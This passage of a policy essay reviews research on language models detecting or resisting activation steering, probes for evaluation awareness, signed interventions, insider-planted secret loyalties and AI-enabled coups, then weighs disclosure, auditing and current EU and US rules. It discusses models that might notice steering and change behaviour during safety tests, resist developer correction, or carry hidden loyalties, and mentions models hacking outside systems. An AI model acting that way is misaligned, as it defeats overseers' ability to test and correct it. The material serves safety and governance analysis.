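Rivera and Africa suggest two causes: the computation that produces the report does not feed back to cancel the vector's effect on the rest of the answer, and the fine-tuning overwrote some of what the model had learned about facts and refusals. After the fine-tuning, Gemma's score on a school mathematics test fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Applying the training changes at 90% strength kept detection at 100% in one test but raised the mathematics score only to 33.2%. No developer would release a model damaged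 this badly. A gentler method might do less harm, but it would probably need to train the model both to report steering and to answer correctly despite it.

### Models with no training for the task

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes experiments that Anthropic first published in October 2025. Lindsey told Claude models that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into their activations, injected a vector for a word such as "dust" or "poetry" on some trials, and asked whether they detected anything. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. This figure should be compared with the 71.2% above, since both require the model to identify the right concept. The production models Lindsey tested gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

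The model had to report the injection before mentioning the word, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own text. But its ability to detect the injection depended heavily on the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the vector. In another failure, where the vector was for "ocean", the model denied any injected thought and then remarked that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed".

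Researchers dispute whether any of this is introspection. Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if it is accurate, depends on the internal state it describes, does so without relying on the model's own output, and draws on an internal representation of that state. Lindsey offers only indirect evidence for the last requirement.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a model could pass Lindsey's test by detecting that something is odd, without detecting that anyone has changed its activations. They added trials in which they left the activations alone and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had both passed a version of the test, often reported these prompts as injections. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third possible answer, neither model could reliably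 tell manipulated prompts from injections.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) take a position in between. They tested 821 concepts on two very large open-weight models. At the best layer, counting only coherent answers, Qwen3 235B reported 53.9% of injections and Llama 3.1 405B reported 31.7%, with no false alarms in 80 trials without an injection. The models were much worse at identifying the concept, and 75% of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple".

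Some of these reports reflect a general tendency to answer "yes". At one setting, the steered Qwen also said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it was as likely to say that a different model had been injected as to say that it had been injected itself. Lederman and Mahowald still found layers where it answered "yes" clearly more often when asked about its own injection than when asked any of the control questions, so they conclude that the models detect an anomaly but mostly guess at its content.

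The best evidence for a real detection mechanism comes from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which traced one inside Gemma 3 27B. By default, a set of "gate" features pushes the model to answer "No". Many other features each respond to a disturbance in a particular direction, and together they suppress the gates. Resetting the gates to their unsteered values reduced detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. The version of Gemma without chat training has no working equivalent and reports an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there is one. In another model family, the ability appeared during preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

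This rules out the simplest explanations, but probably won't satisfy Singh and colleagues. They point out that a simple rule could detect steering reliably by printing "my activations were altered" whenever the activations passed a certain size, without monitoring anything in the richer sense. The gates could be an elaborate rule of that kind. Whether that counts as monitoring doesn't much matter for detecting tampering. The confusion between prompts and injections matters more, because an alarm that a user can set off by writing something strange is little use to a host looking for an intruder. Singh and colleagues expect, though, that training could teach models to tell prompts from injections.

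### Recovering in mid-answer

A model might also resist steering without being asked to look for a vector. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models to explain everyday subjects while steering them towards unrelated ones. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B began explaining probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down, broke off with "Wait, I made a mistake!", and then gave a mostly sensible explanation while the vector was still active.

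Llama restarted in 7.4% of its steered answers and improved in about half of those, for a recovery rate of 3.8%. The other four models, all smaller, stayed below 1%. None of the 7,892 answers without steering contained a restart. Telling Llama to get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic raised the recovery rate to 14.8%.

However, the restarts seem to be mainly a response to the off-topic text. When the researchers gave an unsteered Llama the beginning of an off-topic answer, it restarted 7% to 13.5% of the time, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in a matched comparison. The improvement after a restart is harder to explain. The average score for staying on topic was 8.7 for steered text with no help, 30.4 after an on-topic opening of matching length, and 54.5 after the model's own correction, so about half of the improvement remains unexplained. The correction may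 simply be more useful text than a generic opening, or it may activate some internal process.

This kind of recovery would offer little protection against the edits Eclypsium demonstrated, because advice to stay at home with chest pain is on topic and would not look like a digression.

### Could the model's report serve as a tamper alarm?

An intruder who controls the runtime may also control what the model reports, by changing its instructions, its activations or the finished text. None of these experiments tested edits to the weights, which would alter the model making the report.

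In one of Lindsey's experiments, steering changed what a model reported about itself. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into Opus 4.1's previous answer and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Normally the model called the word an accident. When Lindsey also injected a vector for "bread" into the activations before that answer, the model accepted the word as intentional.

Even without an intruder, a model's answers can fail to reflect what its activations show. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-Coder 32B only while it processed the first part of a conversation, then removed the vector and asked the model about the steering. The probability of "yes" was 0.3%, compared with 0.2% on clean runs. But when they decoded each layer's predicted next word, steered and clean runs differed clearly around layer 60 of 64, and the difference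 shrank again just before the output. Adding a document on how models might introspect raised the probability of "yes" to 39.9% on steered runs and 0.8% on clean runs. The same document made Llama 3.3 70B less accurate, so a host has no prompt it can rely on to bring out the signal.

An independent reader of activations, such as a probe, could use the hidden signal and ignore what the model says, but it would not be perfect either. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built probes to tell test prompts from ordinary conversations in six models. At the best layer, each probe ranked a random test prompt as more test-like than a random ordinary one over 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models almost never mentioned being tested, and the probe's score for a prompt barely predicted whether they would. An alarm based only on the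 probe or only on the model's statements would miss much of what the other picked up.

A reader with a clean copy of the model could do much better, because it could compute what the activations should have been. The steered model has no clean copy to compare itself with. Suppose the clean copy computes (1, 2) for some token and the server's record shows (4, 6). The difference is (3, 4), which is a push of strength 5 in the direction (0.6, 0.8). This comparison is a form of the external verification described earlier. It has the same weakness, because the record must come from somewhere the intruder can't write to. A probe on the compromised server might receive false activations, or its alarm might never leave the machine.

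### Resisting an intruder and resisting the developer

McKenzie and colleagues point out that a model can't distinguish helpful steering from hostile steering, and that resistance could interfere with honesty vectors and other safety measures as easily as with an attack. A developer who trained a model to resist every change to its activations would lose one way to correct it.

*Steerable by Design* (2026) instead builds the developer's control into the model during its earliest training. This doesn't favour the developer over an intruder either, because someone with access to the activations could weaken the built-in control about as much as they could weaken ordinary steering.

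A model that reported steering but didn't resist it would avoid part of this conflict. The developer could still correct it, and its reports would give someone outside the model a reason to investigate. Rivera and Africa's models roughly fit that description, although they lost far too much ability and safety in the process.

Noticing alone could still spoil safety tests that use steering to suppress evaluation awareness. A model that detected the steering vector might conclude that it was being tested and change its behaviour. Rivera and Africa warn that such tests may have only a "limited window of reliability". None of these studies shows a model changing its behaviour in a safety test because it noticed steering, and Opus 4.1's 20% result came with a prompt that explained the experiment.

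Models may learn to detect steering even if developers don't train them to, since ordinary preference training seems to produce some of the ability. Preference training also seems to hide some of that ability. Removing Gemma 3's refusal direction raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. Developers could check whether a model detects the exact vectors used in a test, but they should look at its activations as well as its answers.

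### Signed interventions

If a model can't tell who is steering it, perhaps the developer could prove their identity, but the proof has to come from outside the conversation. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026) describes models that correctly said they couldn't verify a user's claim to be their developer. When the user asked them to devise a test, some then accepted the answers as evidence, and a Qwen model replied "Welcome back", even though the user had only supplied more text.

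Two proposals do this for instructions. *A2AS* (2025) attaches to each prompt a code computed from the prompt's content and origin, so that software can reject an altered prompt before the model reads it. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (2026) has software sign each prompt cryptographically. When an AI agent writes further prompts for itself, each one links to the prompt it came from and can add restrictions but not remove them. Either scheme might have stopped a change to Grok's instructions if the person making it couldn't also sign it.

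Neither scheme covers activations. To extend the idea, the developer could sign each approved steering vector, along with its strength and layers, and the serving software could refuse any steering that doesn't match. This is only a proposal, and none of the work described here tests a model that accepts signed steering and resists the rest. An intruder with enough control of the server could bypass the check and write to the activations directly, so the software would need the kind of hardware protection that attestation can confirm.

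If the model were told that a vector carried its developer's signature, it could accept the correction and still resist an intruder. But in a safety test, the same message would reveal that the developer was experimenting on it. For tests, the developer would have to send the signature to the serving software and an outside auditor but hide it from the model, which would then be no better at distinguishing its developer from an intruder than it is now.

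## Who should be allowed to change a model at runtime, and what should they disclose?

A signature can show that a steering vector came from the developer, but whether the developer should be using it depends on who has the right to change a model and whom they should tell. Current laws hardly address either question for runtime changes, and the few company promises that explicitly mention such changes cover only system prompts.

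### The argument for disclosure

The argument has four premises:

1. Users rely on a model having the character that its developer or host describes.
2. Safety tests describe a model only in the configuration that the testers used.
3. A few insiders can use an undisclosed change to serve themselves at other people's expense.
4. Disclosing changes would do more good than harm.

If all four premises are true, anyone who changes a model at runtime should disclose the change. The argument fails without the last premise, because secrecy could be the better policy if disclosure mainly helped criminals, even if users were relying on the model and insiders were exploiting them.

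The claim about reliance supports disclosing only the changes that would affect what a reasonable user does with an answer. Someone asking a chatbot about shoes has probably never read a developer's account of the model's values, and knows or could easily guess that companies customise their assistants. They rely on something vaguer, roughly that the assistant isn't secretly working for someone else. They don't need to be told that the assistant has been given a pirate persona, but they would want to know that a shoe company had paid for the recommendation. It is sometimes hard to decide which changes should be disclosed. Few patients would mind if a clinic told its assistant to suggest seeing a doctor more often, but they might mind if an insurer told its assistant to suggest it less often.

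The premise about testing has the best evidence behind it. Even vectors meant for harmless purposes can weaken a model's safeguards, sometimes in ways that ordinary safety tests miss. Retesting a model after every change may be impractical, since a service with three system prompts, two chat templates and four steering strengths already has 24 configurations. Disclosure takes much less work. If a safety report specifies the configuration it covers, and the host announces when it runs a different one, readers at least know that the results may not apply.

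The worry about insiders comes mostly from work on secret loyalties. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, examines how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. It describes three dangers: AI systems that are openly loyal to an institution's leaders, systems with hidden loyalties, and powerful systems that only a few people can use. A secretly loyal model would appear to serve everyone while working for one person or a small group. In a summary of the report, Davidson and colleagues warn that a chief executive could use AI's research and hacking abilities to plant loyalties that nobody else could detect. Plotters wouldn't need to control every military system, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

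An insider could attempt a cruder version at runtime, with a hidden instruction or a steering vector. This would leave nothing in the stored weights for a later audit to find, but the insider would have to reapply it after every clean restart. Steering is probably still too imprecise for a loyalty that has to stay hidden until the right moment, and no one is known to have used it this way. The closest real example of an insider redirecting a model is the change to Grok's instructions in May 2025.

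A disclosure rule could help catch someone plotting to tamper with a model, even though the plotter would ignore it. Without the rule, an unexplained vector on a server could be a colleague's ordinary work, but if everyone has to record their changes, other employees who find the vector have a reason to call security.

### What disclosure could cost

Trade secrecy is the weakest of the usual objections to disclosure. A good steering vector may take months of research, but a company can say that it uses one, and what for, without publishing the vector itself. Anthropic and xAI publish entire system prompts, and this doesn't seem to have hurt them much.

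A more serious drawback of disclosure is that it could help people evade the intervention. If a host published the exact direction and floor it used for activation capping, people could use them to look for jailbreaks that the cap would miss. The host can avoid most of this problem by withholding those values. Hiding the existence of the intervention probably adds less protection, since the automated jailbreak tool that Xiong and colleagues used didn't need to know about the steering.

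Anthropic hid a safeguard in Fable 5, presumably so that people wouldn't rephrase their requests until they got a full answer. More people may be evading the safeguard now that Anthropic has made it visible, but the company evidently thought it was still worth having.

Developers also need to fix faults quickly. When Anthropic found that Fable 5's model was responding worse to people discussing suicide, it would have been wrong to delay a better system prompt while someone drafted a notice. But a developer can log a change at once and publish it later. Apple allows itself 90 days to publish Private Cloud Compute software, which seems too long for a few lines of instructions. A few days should be plenty. Delayed publication also needs close supervision in emergencies, since people with bad intentions will want to use it too.

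With these adjustments, the fourth premise seems true for most changes. The resulting duty is narrower than the original argument suggested. Whoever makes a change that matters to users should disclose its purpose soon afterward and share the technical details only with people who can check them.

### Auditors or the public?

Anyone who changes a model at runtime could disclose the details to outside auditors. Most users couldn't interpret a steering vector's layers and strength, but an auditor could load the vector and repeat the safety tests. Disclosing the details only to auditors would also protect trade secrets and keep the information from people trying to evade safety controls.

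Telling only an auditor about a change wouldn't do much for users who rely on the model. If Anthropic had told only an auditor about the hidden safeguard, the auditor might have confirmed that it worked as designed, but the researchers receiving weakened answers would still have thought they were getting the model's best answers. A company that builds a product on a hosted model should also hear about any significant change, even one that users would never notice, so that it can test the product again.

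Auditors are also a poor check on insiders if the insiders choose them. This is now a practical issue because the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety agreement that six AI companies signed in September 2026, calls for outside auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. An auditor writing for Federal News Network (*I audit tech companies for a living*, 2026) wants rules for the profession, partly to stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Desai's firm sells this kind of assessment, and both authors would presumably gain from rules that kept out cheaper rivals. Their concern is still valid, because a company with something to hide will prefer a lenient auditor.

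Auditing a runtime also differs from auditing documents because a change can be gone before the auditor arrives. Suppose someone steers a model for three days in a 90-day quarter. An auditor who inspects the server on one random day has about a 3% chance of seeing the change, and one who inspects it on ten random days has about a 30% chance. A log that nobody can edit afterwards would cover the remaining days, but it would miss changes made outside the system it records. The auditor therefore needs the log, unannounced access to the running machines, and some way to check the log against what the machines are running.

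### Three views of who should have control

One view is that developers should keep control of their models, because they know them best and can correct a fault for every user at once. The Trump administration's approach to the accord is close to this view. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and that his adviser David Sacks credited them with accepting responsibility for safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed the accord but called it only "a start".

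Developer control makes responsibility clear, and the repair to Fable 5 shows how fast it can work. But it leaves the most power with the people Davidson and colleagues worry about most. Good intentions among a developer's leaders may not be enough either. Basu writes that on the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

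Supporters of open-weight models want control over models to be spread widely. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in 2024 that open models keep power from concentrating in a few companies. Users can also run such a model themselves, or compare a host's answers with those from their own copy.

Publishing a model's weights protects users from a dishonest host if they can run the model themselves, but few have the hardware to run a large model, so most will still depend on a host. Publishing the weights also doesn't reveal a loyalty hidden in them. And the developer can't correct a fault in copies that other people have downloaded, or stop those people from steering the model towards harmful answers.

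Davidson and colleagues also want to avoid dependence on one company, but they propose other ways to do it. The abstract of *AI-enabled coups* recommends that AI projects share their best systems with several stakeholders, and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Suppose a government asks three models the same question and acts only when two agree. If each has a 1% chance of having been altered, and the chances are independent, the chance that at least two have been altered is

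3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about 1 in 3,400. The independence matters more than the number of models. If all three ran at the same cloud company, one intruder might be able to alter them all.

On the third view, the checks on a change matter more than who makes it. Anyone with a legitimate reason could change a model, provided the change was recorded in a permanent log, a second person approved it and outsiders audited the results. Davidson and colleagues, who come closest to this view, want AI projects to enforce rules against misuse and audit their systems for secret loyalties, and want governments to increase their oversight. Parts of this arrangement already exist. Anthropic said in May 2025 that access to its model weights required authorisation from two people, mainly to protect against theft, and xAI promised stricter review of prompt changes after the Grok incident.

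Requiring a second employee to approve each change gives more protection when the requester can't choose the approver. Suppose 100 employees can approve changes and two of them are working together. If one can choose the other as approver, the requirement gives no protection against them. If software picks the approver at random from the other 99, the pair has about a 1% chance of success on each attempt, and every refusal leaves a record. Random selection helps less against a chief executive who can pressure all 100, which is why the audit has to come from outside the company.

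These checks should also cover models that only employees use. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, one commenter argued that developers may never need to produce a "helpful-only" model, one that complies even with harmful requests. Someone replied that this was plausible and suggested that developers could make special versions for particular tests and delete the weights afterwards. Steering complicates this proposal because an employee who suppresses refusals at runtime gets something close to a helpful-only model with no extra weights to delete, so only a log would show that it had existed.

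The third view looks best for a large public service because logs and audits give outsiders something to check. Under the other views, users have to trust either the developer or whichever host they use. Smaller hosts may not be able to afford all of these measures, but even a two-person company can keep a log and require both people to approve a change.

### What current rules and promises require

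None of the main rules mentions steering vectors or edits to weights in memory. The table shows what they do cover.

| Rule or promise | Status in December 2026 | Does it cover runtime changes? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: cybersecurity of high-risk systems (Article 15) | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | By interpretation |
| EU AI Act: modification of high-risk systems (Article 25) | Same dates | By interpretation |
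| EU AI Act: cybersecurity of the most capable general-purpose models (Article 55) | Applies now | By interpretation |
| EU AI Act: ban on harmful manipulation | Applies now | By interpretation, in serious cases |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Voluntary | Names the system prompt; other changes by interpretation |
| System prompts published by Anthropic and xAI | Voluntary | Directly, but only the prompts |
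| OpenAI's promise not to compromise objectivity | Voluntary | Directly, but only system messages |
| Developers' commitments to secure their weights | Voluntary | By interpretation; mainly about theft |
| White House accord | Voluntary; first deadlines on 31 December 2026 | By interpretation |

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores people for credit. In June 2026, the EU Council gave final approval to amendments that simplify the law (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The amendments also postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists the start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists and 2 August 2028 for AI built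 into regulated products.

The cybersecurity rule in the European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. An intruder who edited weights in memory would be doing this, although the rule doesn't list that attack among its examples, which include poisoned training data and misleading inputs. The law's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 15*, also mentions attacks on "the underlying ICT infrastructure", which supports applying the rule to servers.

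The rule covers insiders less clearly. An employee with a valid password is arguably not a third party and may not need to exploit anything. The rule also doesn't clearly restrict what a company does to its own system, though Article 15 separately requires consistent performance throughout a system's life, which a secret steering vector might violate. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in both this article and the corresponding one for general-purpose models.

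According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer (an organisation that uses an AI system, whether or not it built it) takes on the legal duties of a provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. Adding a steering vector might count as a substantial modification. A system prompt could more clearly change a system's purpose, for example if an employer instructed a general chatbot to rank job applicants. The original provider must then supply documentation, known failure modes and access for testing, unless it had already ruled out high-risk uses. The law still protects the original provider's trade secrets, so European legislators evidently thought that a company could disclose this information to a business partner and still keep its commercial secrets.

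General-purpose models, such as those behind most chatbots, have separate rules on modification. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, notes that under the Commission's guidelines, only some modifications make a company the provider of a new model. The main test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Steering would almost never meet this test, because preparing a vector takes so little computation. Yet steering can change a model's behaviour as much as some fine-tuning does, so computing power is a poor measure of what users need to know. Orrick points out that for changes below the threshold, neither the Act nor the guidelines settle who must ensure the modified model complies. Possibly nobody has to update its documentation.

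Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must protect the model and its physical infrastructure, and report serious incidents to the authorities, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*. These duties have applied since August 2025. They would probably cover an attack like Eclypsium's on a developer's own servers. It is much less clear what they could require when an unrelated host runs an open-weight model, because the developer doesn't control those machines.

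Developers can use the EU code of practice to show that they comply with these duties. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to give the EU's AI Office a report on each model, including the model's system prompt. This is the most direct reference to a runtime setting in the EU rules, but the report goes to a regulator, and the code doesn't require the report to include steering vectors. The code's security measures address threats from insiders as well as outside attackers, but they focus on preventing the theft of unreleased weights.

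The Act also bans harmful manipulation and deception, as the European Commission's *AI Act* explains. Someone who secretly steered a model to keep patients away from hospital might break this rule, but a bias towards one brand of shoes probably wouldn't do enough harm to break it.

In the United States, the White House accord creates no new legal requirements. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to assess it, and have an independent board committee oversee it all. An auditor could reasonably interpret "deployment" to include every prompt and vector in use. But the accord is mainly about what models do, such as hacking or helping with biological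 threats, and a company could satisfy its wording without recording who had changed a model.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports the deadlines that the companies accepted in December. By 31 December 2026, each must form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by the same date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

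The accord's signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, whose cloud services run models for many other companies, have not signed. If an Amazon or Microsoft employee altered a customer's running model, the accord would not require anyone to log the change or tell the customer.
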